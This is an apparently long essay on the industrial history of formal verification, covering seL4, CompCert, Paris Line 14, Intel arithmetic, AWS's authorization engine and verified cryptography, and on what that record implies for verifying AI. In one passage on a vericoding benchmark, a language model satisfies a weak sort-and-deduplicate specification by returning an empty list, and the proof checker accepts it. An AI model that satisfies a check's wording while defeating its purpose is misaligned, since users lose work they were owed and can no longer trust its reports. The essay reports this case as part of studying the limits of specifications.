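# What the industrial history of formal verification predicts for verifying AI

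## What formal verification is and what the record is asked to predict

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system satisfies a written specification in every case covered by a mathematical model of the system. Engineers can also find faults by testing the system on chosen inputs, but however many tests pass, the inputs they didn't try remain unchecked. A proof covers those inputs too, as long as the model includes them.

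The best-known products of formal verification are seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a machine's memory and hardware), and CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into machine code. Engineers have also proved properties of chips, railway controllers and cryptographic libraries. The method stayed rare elsewhere. Donaldson (2026), who worked mainly on formal methods for twelve years before moving to automated testing, remembers "islands of success" in a field with very little practical impact. Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that even engineers who write software for aircraft and medical devices seldom use formal verification.

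AI systems now write programs and proofs, and some researchers hope to prove things about AI systems themselves. Whether that hope is reasonable depends partly on why proof worked where it did.

### The sorting example

The specification of a routine, such as one that sorts a list of numbers, is a precise statement in logic of what the routine must do. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) divides a specification into a signature, which gives the routine's name and its input and output types, and a set of conditions. Preconditions are properties the input is assumed to have, and postconditions are properties the output must then have.

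The obvious postcondition for a sorting routine is that no number in the output comes before a smaller one. A routine that throws its input away and returns an empty list satisfies this specification, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. It is easy to write a valid proof of this, even though the routine is useless.

The repair is a further clause: the output must contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. *Week 9*, a lesson from a programming course that uses the proof assistant Lean, combines the two clauses into one definition of a correct sort:

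∀ xs: sorted(sort(xs)) ∧ sort(xs) ~ xs

In words, for every list xs, the result of sorting xs is in order and is a permutation (a rearrangement) of xs. The second condition must count repeats, because otherwise a routine could turn 3, 3, 1 into 1, 3 and pass. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) uses the same two-part definition for a more elaborate algorithm.

The empty list no longer passes, but the specification doesn't limit how long the routine may take. It also doesn't always determine a single correct output. The University of Texas teaching page *specifications for a sorting program* orders records by a key, and its order clause accepts two records with the same key in either order. A fully verified routine could therefore sort a mailbox by sender but put each sender's messages out of date order. Whether that is a bug depends on what the user wanted,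 which a proof cannot settle.

The empty list has also turned up outside the classroom. Bursuc and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof. One task was to sort a list and remove duplicates. Its specification required the output to be in order and to contain a number exactly when that number is in the input and occurs once in the output. A model returned the empty list. No number is in an empty list or occurs once in it, so both sides of "exactly when" are false for every number and the condition holds. The proof checker correctly accepted the answer. A comment in the same file gave a sample list with its right answer, 0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123, and running that example would have exposed the fault.

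When the team inspected a few randomly chosen successful outputs for each language and data source, roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of their originals. These were benchmark tasks, many translated by machine, so the rates are weak evidence about industrial specifications. But the same problem can arise in industry, because a checker can only confirm that a program meets its written specification, not that the specification matches what the author meant.

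### Making a proof and checking it

In interactive proof, a person writes the argument in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, which checks every step. *Week 9* does this for insertion sort, a method that sets aside the first number, sorts the rest, and then inserts the first number where it belongs. The proof has the same shape as the program:

1. An empty list is in order.
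2. Suppose the rest of the list is in order after sorting, and a new number arrives.
3. If the new number is no larger than the one at the front, it goes in front, and the list is still in order.
4. If it is larger, it goes in further back. The front number stays where it is, and it is still no larger than anything behind it, the newcomer included.

Step 1 covers lists of length zero, and the other steps extend the result from each length to the next, so the result holds for lists of every length. A similar argument shows that insertion adds one number and loses none. Together the two arguments prove the full specification.

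Finding such an argument can take enormous effort, but checking one is mechanical, and seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* calls it "an easy problem for computers". In a proof assistant, a small piece of code called the proof kernel accepts or rejects every step. This asymmetry between finding and checking explains much of the present interest in AI-written proofs. Kleppmann points out that if a language model produces nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Users therefore need to trust only the checker, not the model.

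In model checking, a program replaces the human argument by exploring every state that a model of the system can reach. If it finds a violation, it reports the steps that led there. The difficulty is the number of states. There are 100,000 lists of five single digits and ten billion lists of ten, and a real sorting routine accepts lists of any length. In systems with many interacting parts, the number of states likewise typically grows exponentially with the number of parts. This is called the state explosion problem. Researchers have found ways to merge equivalent states, skip redundant ones or represent large sets of them compactly. Donaldson credits these methods with dramatic gains but notes that each has limits, because the underlying problems are intractable or, for programs with unbounded memory, undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them in every case.

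Tools such as Dafny and Verus fall between the two approaches. The programmer annotates the code with conditions and hints, such as loop invariants (statements that stay true on every pass through a loop). The tool then translates the annotated code into logical formulas and sends them to an SMT solver, a program that automatically determines whether formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data can be satisfied.

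### What stays on trust

The result of any method depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the proof to mean what people take it to mean. For the sorting routine, this includes the specification, the axioms of the logic, the proof kernel, the compiler and the processor.

The seL4 project publishes a list of the assumptions behind its proof. The proof assumes that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct, along with about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. It also assumes that the hardware works as the formal model describes, and that devices able to write to memory directly are absent or well behaved. The confidentiality proof covers storage inside the kernel but not timing, so an attacker might still learn a secret from how long an operation takes. Separately from the list, the developers assume that the axioms of the logic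 are consistent and that the proof assistant checks this proof correctly. They advise anyone who worries about the proof to worry about the listed assumptions instead.

A trusted base can shrink as tools improve: the project's research paper, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler was correct, but an automatic tool now verifies the compiled output for some processors. Some assumptions will always remain because they concern the physical world. For example, the prediction no longer holds if a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory.

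AI authorship does not remove this dependence. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents built verified checkers for the output of other programs. The project still depends on the correctness of Isabelle's kernel and code generator, two compilers and the front end of Verus. Its reviews of the specifications found defects, some of them in the published standards. The paper also warns about the last few lines of a program, because a verified checker that computes the right verdict but prints the wrong one does not help the user.

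*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares AI failures with older engineering disasters, argues that a proof about one component does not cover what happens when components interact, even if every component's assumptions hold.

### Three things "verifying AI" can mean

A verification claim has three parts: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a property. The claim is that the system, running in that environment, always has the property. People use "verifying AI" for three different targets, and these parts are harder to write down for some than for others.

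One target is software that AI writes. These are ordinary programs, and a sorting routine needs the same specification whether a person or a language model wrote it, so past experience should transfer best here. Kleppmann is referring to this kind of software when he says he would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have humans review it.

Another is the conventional software around a model: the code that serves requests, keeps customers' data apart and enforces permissions. People write this code from rules too, or have an AI write it. Donaldson and colleagues at Imperial College London and EPFL have begun a project called Keystone, with money from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, to build verified software for running large language models. Donaldson finds the target attractive because its specification is unusually clean. A language model computes its next token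 (a word or fragment of a word) as a well-defined mathematical function of its weights and the preceding text, and the fast, heavily optimised server has to compute the same function. Success would show that the server computes this function correctly, but the server would still deliver harmful advice if that were the function's output.

The remaining subjects for verification are the learned model's own behaviour and its effects on the world. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists verification that an AI system meets its specification among its research areas. The model is available in full detail, as numbers set by training, but the property to be proved is hard to define. Nobody has a definition of "harmless advice" as precise as the definition of "in order". Narrower properties are easier to state, such as the claim that small changes to an image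 cannot change a network's output beyond a given limit. Claims about effects outside the computer also need a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions change its surroundings. The older projects offer little guidance on world models. seL4's proof, for example, has to assume that a processor behaves as specified, but it needs no assumptions about how people respond to what they read.

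So the record could support optimism about verifying AI-written code but provide little evidence about verifying AI behaviour. An argument that moves from one verification target to another needs separate evidence for the second.

### Four conditions, and the trouble with a record of successes

People who explain past successes commonly credit four conditions:

- A small trusted core: the part that matters is compact and separate from everything else.
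- A crisp specification: people agree on what the system must do and can write it in logic.
- Stable interfaces: the code and its connections to other code seldom change, so old proofs stay valid.
- A high cost of failure: faults are expensive enough to justify paying for proof.

*Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (Brugger, Denis and Müller, 2025) provides some systematic evidence for these conditions, based on interviews with 30 practitioners, 29 of which were analysed. Twenty-two people cited criticality, or how serious a failure would be, as a key criterion for when verification is useful. Eleven said that verification needs well-defined requirements, six mentioned size and complexity, and four preferred code whose proofs would need little upkeep. The interviews were open-ended, so these figures count the people who raised each point, not everyone who would agree with it. Still,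 the support is strongest for criticality, which explains why somebody pays for a proof more than why the proof succeeds.

Stability is also less clear-cut than the list suggests. The interviewers report a consensus that verification should target "frozen" code. Members of the seL4 project, whom Donaldson quotes, found that the interfaces between their own proof tasks were "rarely small or stable", but they still completed the proof.

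The larger problem is selection. Case histories show how often successful projects had a given condition. A forecaster needs to know how often projects with that condition succeed. Suppose that twenty celebrated projects all had a small trusted core. This looks decisive until one learns of two hundred other teams that also chose a small core, gave up and published nothing, in which case the success rate is one in eleven. (The numbers are invented. Nobody seems to have the real ones.)

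*Federated Formal Verification* (2026) claims that practitioners working at production scale routinely abandon verification once they expect it to take longer than the project allows. As evidence, it lists eight software libraries that keep copies of data in agreement across machines, none with a published machine-checked proof of its implementation. Readers can check this, but it does not show that anybody tried and gave up. Brugger and colleagues gathered better evidence by asking every interviewee about a failure as well as a success. However, they recruited mainly through professional contacts, 17 of their 30 participants develop tools that they themselves use, and the sample was unlikely to include people who had left the field in frustration. The benefits of verification are also hard to count, because there is no record of the crashes that proofs prevented.

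The record contains few cases, mostly successful ones, so it cannot give a probability that a new project will succeed. It is better evidence of how verification worked, including what people had to write down, what they took on trust, and where the labour went. Even this evidence needs sorting by cause, because the technology has changed. Some past obstacles came from the price of expert labour, and Donaldson thinks the language models of late 2025 brought a step change in that area. He is much less sure that AI helps with state explosion, since a capable model cannot make a system's state space smaller. A proof checker also cannot detect that a specification is wrong, whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

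If proof becomes cheap, the high cost of failure should be the first of the four conditions to relax, because its role was to justify the expense. The need for a crisp specification seems the hardest to relax. Some practitioners told Brugger and colleagues that turning a user's intent into a formal statement was already the bottleneck, more than the proof itself.

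## Case histories of success and the conditions they shared

The four conditions come mostly from practitioners' accounts of their own work, so they are worth checking against the five projects that dominate the literature: the seL4 kernel, the CompCert compiler, the controller of Paris Métro Line 14, Intel's floating-point hardware, and the engine that decides access requests at Amazon Web Services (AWS). Three of the five succeeded without at least one of the conditions.

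### What each project proved

The central seL4 proof establishes functional correctness, meaning that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows. The original proof covered about 8,500 lines of C. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe the security properties that the team then added. Integrity means that nobody can change data without permission, availability means that nobody can take away a program's resources without authority, and confidentiality means that a separated program cannot read or infer another's data. The team proved these properties about the abstract specification, which was much easier than proving them about the code, and the functional correctness proof showed that they hold for the code too. If a kernel fails, everything running on it also fails, which in seL4's case includes software in autonomous aircraft and,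 since 2024, mass-produced electric cars.

The seL4 kernel later gained real-time scheduling and support for virtual machines, and the proofs moved from one generation of ARM processor to the next. Some proofs lag behind the code. In *seL4*, Gernot Heiser, one of the kernel's creators, expects the proof of the real-time version to be complete in 2027.

CompCert has a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the C source program prescribes. The proof covers a subset of C and concerns only the translation, so compiling a program does not remove its memory bugs. Donaldson puts the compiler at about 6,000 lines, with another 4,000 defining the languages it translates between. Its interfaces are the C language and the processor's instructions, which other people control and which change slowly. The harm from a compiler fault depends on what the miscompiled program controls.

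Line 14 is a driverless metro, and a fault in its safety software could lead to a collision. Its engineers used the B method, in which they write an abstract model of the software and refine it in steps until a translator can turn it into ordinary code. At each step they prove that the new version respects the previous one. *Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999) presents the result as a successful use of B in a large project. The engineers wrote more than 110,000 lines of B models, which became 86,000 lines of Ada code, about ten times the size of seL4. *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2023) describes a later and larger B project, the 150,000-line automatic pilot for the shuttle at Charles de Gaulle airport.

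Intel turned to formal proof for its arithmetic circuits after the Pentium division flaw of 1994. Its engineers proved that circuits for operations such as division return exactly the rounded result that the IEEE 754 floating-point standard requires. Each proof covers the circuit for one operation, a small part of a processor. The standard has defined the correct results since 1985, although designers change the circuits from one generation to the next. A fault is expensive because an update cannot replace the circuits in a chip that has already been sold.

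The AWS engine is the most recent of the five. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes how the engine allows or denies each request based on customers' policies about who may do what with which data. More than 200 services together call it over a billion times a second. The team wrote a specification in Dafny, then a faster implementation, and proved that the two give the same answer on every input. For example, matching a pattern such as "photo-*.jpg" can take exponential time with the specification's method but takes at most quadratic time with the implementation's. The team also proved 52 facts about the specification itself, including that an explicit denial in any policy overrides every permission.

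The implementation is 2,751 lines of Dafny, which a purpose-built compiler translates into 3,303 lines of Java. Nobody has proved the compiler correct, so it remains in the trusted base, but the team tested it heavily and kept its output readable enough for colleagues to review.

### Which conditions each project met

A cell that starts with "No" means the project succeeded without that condition. The last column shows whether somebody designed or restructured the system so that it could be proved, which is a fifth candidate condition.

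| Case | Small core | Crisp specification | Stable interface | High cost of failure | Designed for proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Yes: about 8,500 lines of C | Yes, once the team had written it | No, in part: features and processors changed | Yes: the whole machine depends on it | Yes, in part: tiny and sequential, but written in C |
| CompCert | Yes: about 6,000 lines | Yes: source and output must behave alike | Yes: the C language and processor instructions | Varies with the program it compiles | Yes: written in a proof assistant's own language |
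| Line 14 | No: 86,000 lines of Ada | Yes: a formal model of the safety software | Probably: suppliers reuse B models for new metros | Yes: driverless trains with passengers | Yes: code refined from proved models |
| Intel floating point | Yes: one operation at a time | Yes: a published arithmetic standard | Yes for the results; circuits change | Yes: nobody can patch a sold chip's circuits | No: designers optimised for speed |
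| AWS engine | Yes: 2,751 lines of Dafny | No, at the start: the team recovered it from the old engine | Yes outside; no inside | Yes: it guards customers' data | Yes: rewritten from Java |

The "crisp specification" column is less informative than it looks, because a proof can't be finished without a specification and so every success has one by the end. Projects could still differ in whether they started with a usable specification, and the one at AWS didn't. Chakarov and colleagues note that most earlier projects implemented a published standard, whereas theirs had to reproduce the behaviour of a ten-year-old program.

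"Stable interface" also conflates the stability of an interface with the stability of the code behind it. At AWS the outer interface was one function whose answers must not change for existing customers, but the code behind it was supposed to change. Engineers had become reluctant to deploy complex changes, so the team adopted verification to prove that an optimised version still gave the old answers. HCSS's *Evolving Verified Cloud Authorization*, the abstract of a talk on the project, describes the engine as part of a large, actively developed code base where many developers don't know formal methods. Such a code base is close to the opposite of the "frozen" code that practitioners recommend.

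seL4 obtained some stability by design. Klein and colleagues built a general kernel that supplies mechanisms, such as passing a message or separating two programs' memory, and leaves the policy of who may talk to whom to each system's configuration. A new product changes the configuration and leaves the verified code alone.

Line 14 is the awkward case for the small core. A possible explanation starts from Heiser's observation that verification effort grows with the square of the size of the specification. If a specification of size n costs n² to verify, then k equal and independent modules cost

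k × (n/k)² = n²/k

so ten modules would cost a tenth as much as one block of the same total size. Heiser calls this highly optimistic, since the modules' specifications would almost certainly add up to more than n. But it suggests that the size of the largest piece matters more than the size of the whole. B development works through many separate refinement steps, and the AWS team likewise verified each function individually. seL4 couldn't lean on modules much, because the functions of a minimal kernel depend heavily on one another, and so for seL4 the total size really did matter.

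### Building a system so that it can be proved

The AWS team first considered verifying the existing Java code, but the available tools did not handle its exceptions, mutable data and memory use well. When the team looked at earlier successes, it found that most had used a programming environment designed for proof from the start, so it rewrote the engine in Dafny. CompCert's developers had likewise written their compiler in the language of the proof assistant Rocq. They also left out some aggressive optimisations that other compilers use, because nobody had verified them, so the compiled programs can be slower.

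On SACEM, a train-control system that preceded Line 14's, the Paris railway engineers respecified and proved software that already existed. They found about twenty errors, and the system entered service a year late. For Line 14 they instead chose a method that builds the proof along with the code, and they applied it to code that runs in sequence without interruption, which suits the method. It did not cover real-time behaviour or low-level system software.

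seL4 passes this test too, with some reservations. The developers wrote a prototype in Haskell, a language closer to mathematics than C, and from it obtained an intermediate specification between the abstract one and the C code. They kept to a subset of C. The kernel also has no memory allocator of its own, because user programs have to supply any memory it needs. That removes a component that somebody would otherwise have had to verify, although Heiser presents it mainly as a defence against programs that try to exhaust the kernel's memory.

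However, much of this design predates the proof. seL4 belongs to the L4 family of microkernels, whose designers already held that a kernel should contain nothing that could run outside it, so seL4 would have been small anyway. We therefore cannot use the original seL4 proof to separate the effect of designing a kernel for proof from the effect of keeping it small.

Intel succeeded even though its designers wanted fast circuits and the people doing the proofs largely had to accept those circuits as they were. Automatic methods could do more of the proving than they could for a kernel or a compiler, because a circuit has a finite number of states and its specification was exact. Designing for proof seems to matter most where automatic methods are not enough.

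### GPUVerify: a crisp property and unpredictable tools

Donaldson and his colleagues started GPUVerify in 2011 with a target that appears to meet the usual conditions for success. A GPU kernel is a function that thousands of threads run at once on a graphics processor. The team wanted to prove a single property of these kernels, the absence of data races. A data race happens when two threads use the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing determines which goes first. The absence of races is a precise property and is the same for every program.

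GPUVerify could turn a program with thousands of threads into an ordinary sequential one. If threads coordinate only at barriers, points where they all wait for each other, a kernel without races gives the same result whatever order the threads run in, so the tool needs to check only one order. A race involves just two threads, so the tool can check an arbitrary pair, as long as it assumes very little about what the other threads have written to shared memory. GPUVerify then generated candidate loop invariants from patterns seen in real kernels, discarded those it couldn't prove, and used an SMT solver to check the rest.

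This worked for most kernels in the public benchmark suites, and it found several real races. When it didn't work, the user got a report of a possible race that at first glance looked just like a real one. Switching solvers could change the running time drastically, and even an optimisation that simplified a program could make some kernels much slower to verify. The tool also raised false alarms on kernels whose safety depended on values other threads had written, unless someone added more invariants by hand.

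GPUVerify did not clearly fail any of the first four conditions. Donaldson attributes its limits to the unpredictability of the automated reasoning rather than the size of the kernels. GPUVerify lacked the fifth condition because it had to accept kernels as programmers had written them, and the team could not reasonably expect those programmers to supply intricate invariants.

AWS ran into the same weakness in SMT solvers and overcame it. Most changes to its code or tools broke at least one proof, even when the change was unrelated to that proof, and repairs delayed deployment by up to 14 days. But the AWS engineers owned both the code and the proofs. They rewrote the worst proofs to give the solver fewer definitions to consider at a time, and the number of proof conditions that the team's checks flagged as brittle fell from 41 to 4. They also had a reason to persist, since a wrong answer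 could expose a customer's data. Ruling out a race in an ordinary graphics program would seldom justify that much labour, which is presumably part of why full automation appealed to the GPUVerify team.

After his talks, people often asked Donaldson whether anyone could trust the GPU compiler, and that question drew him away from his earlier work. An undergraduate, Christopher Lidbury, built a tool that generated random programs and compared the results from different compilers. It found more than 50 bugs in compilers for OpenCL, a language for GPU programs, and raised no false alarms.

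Donaldson then turned to graphics compilers, where the specification condition does fail. The precision of floating-point arithmetic in the graphics language GLSL is deliberately left loose to suit many kinds of hardware, so a program has no single correct image. He concluded that nobody could verify a compiler against such a loose specification. His team instead compared images from variants of a program that should have produced the same image, and found bugs on every combination of GPU and driver it tested. Intel's engineers also proved properties of floating-point arithmetic, but they had a standard that defined the correct result.

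### seL4 on more than one core

Nearly every modern processor has several cores, which run programs at the same time. seL4 can use several cores, but its proof applies only when it runs on one. Lewis (2024), in *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification*, called seL4 the world's most highly assured kernel, but added in a footnote that this was true "only when running on a single core".

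The existing proof applies only if the kernel runs sequentially and without interference. If several cores share one kernel, another core may change the kernel's data between any two steps, so a fact established at one step may be false by the next. In *Multiprocessing on seL4 with verified kernels*, McLeod (2022) compared this arrangement, which he labelled "hard to verify", with a partitioned multikernel, in which each core has its own kernel and its own share of the data. Partitioning keeps concurrency out of the kernel, but software outside it must then handle communication between cores. Starting one verified kernel per core isn't enough, because the single-core proof doesn't rule out one copy overwriting another's data.

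Researchers have been working on verifying multicore kernels for a long time. von Tessin observed that earlier research had kept to single-processor kernels because of the complexity of verification, and proposed a "clustered multikernel" that minimizes shared data. He developed a way to extend the existing correctness proof to the new design, and applied it to seL4. Researchers on a separate project tried to reason directly about how steps interleave. They proved the main correctness property of a smaller operating system, eChronos, but Trustworthy Systems' *Multicore seL4 Verification* lists the project as on hold and seeking funding to finish the seL4 part.

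In March 2026 seL4's proofs still covered only a single core, and Heiser described verification of a multikernel as in progress. At the seL4 Summit (2026) in September, Riverside Research presented a proof-of-concept prototype of another design, in which one kernel serves several cores. The prototype implements three basic functions.

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes the gap to a lack of frameworks for reasoning about concurrent systems. That seems too strong, since Klein and colleagues count the verification of concurrency in CertiKOS, another kernel, among the field's breakthroughs, and von Tessin had a method for seL4 itself. The funding notice suggests instead that the proof was possible but hard, and that nobody was paying for it. In any case, the kernel was still small, its purpose was still clear and its failures were no less serious, but it no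 longer had the sequential execution on which the original proof relied.

### Causes or marks of selection

High stakes seem to be common among these successes mostly because they influence which projects get verified, since they don't make proofs easier. They don't guarantee funding either, as multicore seL4 shows. For Cedar, another authorization system, Amazon's engineers proved properties of an executable specification in Lean, wrote the actual program by hand in Rust, and tested it against the specification. Cedar also decides who may see what, so high stakes alone don't determine how much a team proves.

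Small size is more plausibly a cause of success, because there is a mechanism behind it, though Line 14 suggests that the pieces need to be small, not the whole system. The outer interface matters because it affects adoption. The developers of miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that secures web connections, worked on it for ten years. The proof succeeded, but applications would need rewriting to use miTLS because its interface differs from that of OpenSSL, the popular unverified library, and few have adopted it. AWS avoided this problem by keeping the old engine's interface and behaviour.

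The fifth condition has the best causal evidence, because some of the comparisons hold other things roughly constant. Single-core and multicore seL4 have the same purpose and overlapping teams, and differ mainly in whether the kernel must handle concurrency. At AWS, the same engineers had the same proofs before and after restructuring, and brittleness fell sharply. But there are only a few such observations. The AWS team never completed a serious attempt to verify the Java code, so its decision to rewrite reflects a judgement about the tools of around 2020. Rewriting may also partly reflect commitment, since an organisation willing to spend four years replacing a working engine would probably have pushed through other obstacles too.

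Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* gives another explanation for why the verified core was small and separate. Galois, a formal methods company, argues that verified systems are isolated because proof tools rely on incompatible definitions of the same languages and machines, so proofs from different tools can rarely be combined. If so, the successes were compact partly because the tools were limited, and shared foundations would make a small, separate core less necessary. Galois has an interest in the work it recommends, but its argument fits Line 14 and AWS, where people divided a proof and recombined it within a single framework.

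For AI, the freedom to restructure a system therefore matters more than its size. A team that wants verified software from a language model can ask for it to be written in Dafny from the start and rewritten if the proof goes badly. The team has much less freedom to restructure the language model itself, because its behaviour comes from numbers set by training rather than written by engineers.

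## Where the specifications of verified systems came from

All five landmark projects ended with a precise specification, but their teams started from very different material. Intel's engineers had a published standard for arithmetic, while Amazon's had a ten-year-old program. The starting material matters because a proof checker only compares the code with the specification. To check whether the specification matches what people wanted, a team has to compare it with something outside the proof, and the starting material is usually the best thing available.

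### Technical standards

The most convenient source for a specification is a technical standard that already defines the right answer exactly. IEEE 754 does this for floating-point arithmetic, and RFC 8439 does it for ChaCha20-Poly1305, a common encryption scheme. The US standards agency NIST publishes similar documents. For *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), Ho, Fournet and colleagues wrote Lean specifications for eight groups of cryptographic algorithms, mostly from NIST and internet standards, and used the specifications to verify code for SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows.

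One of these standards defines ML-KEM, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, designed to withstand quantum computers. The standard's text is 3,628 lines long, and the core of the formal version is 308. The team copies the standard's pseudocode line by line so that a reviewer can read the two side by side. When the standard uses a loop where a mathematician would prefer a single function, the team keeps the loop and separately proves that the simpler form is equivalent.

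The researchers wrote some specifications by hand and drafted others with AI agents. Early in the project, verifying one layer of ML-KEM took them about six months. By September 2026, an agent took about a week to formalise, implement and verify another algorithm, followed by a few days of human review.

The specifications are executable, so the team runs them on official test vectors, which are inputs published with their correct outputs. The team also proves properties that should hold if the transcription is right, for example that decryption reverses encryption. For ML-KEM, where decryption can fail with a tiny probability, the team proved the standard's bound on that probability.

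Even a good standard leaves some behaviour unspecified. The SHA-3 standard, which defines a family of functions that compute a short fingerprint of a message, assumes the whole message arrives at once. SymCrypt can also take in a message and release the output in pieces. The verification team had to specify that behaviour itself, by adding a record (used only in the proof) of every byte taken in or given out so far. The proof exposed a bug in this part of the code. If a program asked for output in several uneven pieces, some of the bytes could be wrong. SymCrypt's developers independently found the same bug through testing.

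### A prose standard turned into mathematics

The C language has a standard too, but it is written in prose and deliberately leaves some behaviour open. For example, a compiler may call either function first in the expression f() + g(). CompCert's proof needs a mathematical definition of what each program in its subset of C does, so the compiler's developers had to write one. They had no official mathematical version to compare it with. Readers can check the definition against the prose standard, and they can test it on examples using CompCert's interpreter, which runs programs directly from the definition.

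The seL4 team also needed a formal definition of C, but found a way to depend on it less. As Klein and colleagues explain, an automatic tool compares the kernel's machine code with the team's formal reading of its C code. If this reading departs from the C standard, the proof still holds for the machine code as long as the compiler departs from the standard in the same way. Otherwise, the comparison fails and somebody investigates. The definition of C is therefore only an intermediate step for seL4. CompCert can't use this approach, because its theorem relates the compiled code to the meaning of the C program.

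### A prototype written to be formalised

No standard defines what a microkernel should do, and seL4's designers were still working that out when the project began. *Towards a Practical, Verified Kernel* describes the resulting conflict between kernel development and formal methods. Successful kernels usually come from repeated low-level experiments, in which developers sometimes change the interface to gain speed, while formal methods typically start from a high-level model and work down.

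The team addressed this with the Haskell prototype, which was both a specification and a reference implementation. It could run real application programs when connected to a hardware simulator, so the designers could find awkward interfaces by using them. A tool then turned the Haskell into an intermediate specification that was detailed down to the level of 32-bit words and linked lists in memory.

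*3 Years After L4 Verified* (2012), a set of slides from NICTA, the Australian institute that developed seL4, shows the work moving back and forth between an operating-systems team and a formal-methods team. Bugs, disappointing performance and requests for new features each led to another round of work. In *Running the Manual* (2006), Derrin, Elphinstone and colleagues report that working with a prototype gave them a more mature design in less time. They were judging their own method, however, and nobody built another seL4 without a prototype to compare it with.

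Nobody has to trust the prototype any more, because the proof connects the abstract specification to the machine code. But Klein and colleagues acknowledge that this proof doesn't show that the specified behaviour is what was intended. Their later security proofs partly check this. If the abstract specification had let one program overwrite another's memory without permission, the proof of integrity would have failed.

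### An older implementation

At Amazon, the old authorization engine was the reference for correct behaviour because customers relied on what it did. Chakarov and colleagues read its Java code and its internal and public documentation, and wrote a specification of the behaviour they found. They wanted to run the specification against the old engine straight away, but in early 2020 Dafny couldn't yet produce Java. So they spent about two months writing a temporary 1,100-line model in Scala, a language that works with Java.

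Random testing of the model was hard because authorization denies by default, so nearly every random request was refused immediately and exercised little of the code. The team wrote generators by hand to produce policies and requests that were likely to match. After about three person-months, the tests reached 83% of the program's instructions and had revealed 13 differences between the model and the old engine.

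The team later ran the new engine alongside the old one on live requests throughout 2023. This exposed seven more mismatches, all of which came from the specification rather than the proofs or tools. In one case, the team had deliberately dropped milliseconds from dates and times to simplify the proofs, reasoning that a policy change takes seconds to spread through a global cloud. The old engine kept the milliseconds, so the two engines sometimes gave different answers. The proof could not have caught this because the new code met the specification.

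The eighth and final version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ live samples. That is an enormous test, but the engine answers a billion requests a second. If n independent samples contain no mismatch, a standard rule of thumb puts the true rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Here that gives

3/10¹⁵ × 10⁹ per second = 3 × 10⁻⁶ per second

so one mismatch every four days would still be compatible with the result. Real requests also repeat one another, which makes the samples less informative than independent ones would be. On the other hand, the team kept the old engine running as the shadow for a month after the launch and again found no differences. The link between the new code and its specification is a proof, while the link between the specification and the old engine is this kind of statistical evidence.

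A specification based on an old program also inherits the program's mistakes. The 52 facts the team proved helped guard against this, because many came from what customers had been told, and a failed proof might have revealed that the old engine didn't behave as documented.

New code can also serve as the reference. HCSS's *Verification-Guided Development of the Cedar Authorization Language* (2023), the abstract of a conference talk, describes how Amazon's engineers sometimes treated Cedar's Rust code as the specification when checking the accuracy of their formal model. The comparison and related tests found dozens of bugs in both the model and the code.

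### Safety requirements refined with engineers

Line 14's specification started from hazards. "Two trains must not collide" is clear to a passenger, but the control software has only reports about trains, so engineers have to restate the hazard in terms of data that the software holds. A simplified attempt divides the track into blocks and requires that

for every block b, the number of trains in b is at most 1

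A rule that two trains must never occupy the same block is precise but too weak, because trains on either side of a block boundary satisfy it and can still collide. Requiring an empty block between trains helps only if a train can stop within one block, which depends on its speed, its brakes and the slope of the track. Somebody who knows the railway has to supply these facts, and the proof assumes they are correct.

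The real model was far more detailed than this, and the engineers treated checking it as a separate job from proving the code. Behm and colleagues cite two internal manuals, one on the B method and one on validation. The first model in the chain of refinements has no earlier model to be compared with, so people who understand trains have to judge whether it is right.

### Properties that need no purpose

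Some specifications apply to almost any program. A person can require that a program never crash, or that it contain no data races, without knowing what the program is for. The designers of a language or tool write such a property once, and nobody has to rewrite it for each new program.

Ho and colleagues prove one such property, that the Rust code never panics (stops because of an error such as an arithmetic overflow). One of their examples is a short function that finds the remainder when x is divided by 3,329, using multiplication and a shift instead of a slow division. The function can overflow for very large x, so the team has to assume that x is less than twice 3,329 and prove that every caller respects the limit. Proving that a program never panics can therefore require facts about how it works, even though the property can be stated without knowing what the program is for.

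These properties allow a great deal of bad behaviour. In code for FrodoKEM, another method for agreeing on keys, the team found a bug in a function meant to check whether two lists of 16-bit numbers were equal. It shifted a number by 8 places instead of 16, so it could report that 0 and 65,535 were equal. As a result, the scheme returned a value that depended on a secret when it should have rejected the input. The function wouldn't crash on lists of equal length, so a proof that it never panics would have succeeded. The team caught the bug because its specification also stated what the function was meant to do.

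### Which AI properties have a source

Some properties of AI systems have a counterpart to these sources.

| Source | Past case | Nearest counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standard | ML-KEM | Arithmetic and encryption in the surrounding software |
| Prose standard | C, for CompCert | Developers' published rules for model behaviour |
| Prototype | seL4's Haskell kernel | A simple, slow program that runs the model |
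| Older implementation | Amazon's engine | Tables of aircraft collision advice |
| Refined safety requirements | Line 14 | Limits on an agent's actions in a narrow job |
| Generic property | No panics, no data races | Robustness to small changes in the input |

The software that runs a language model is the easiest to specify, because the transformer (the type of network inside most language models) already has an exact mathematical definition. A short program written directly from that definition can serve as the reference. Donaldson wants to prove that a production server's optimisations, such as processing several users' requests together, don't change the function being computed.

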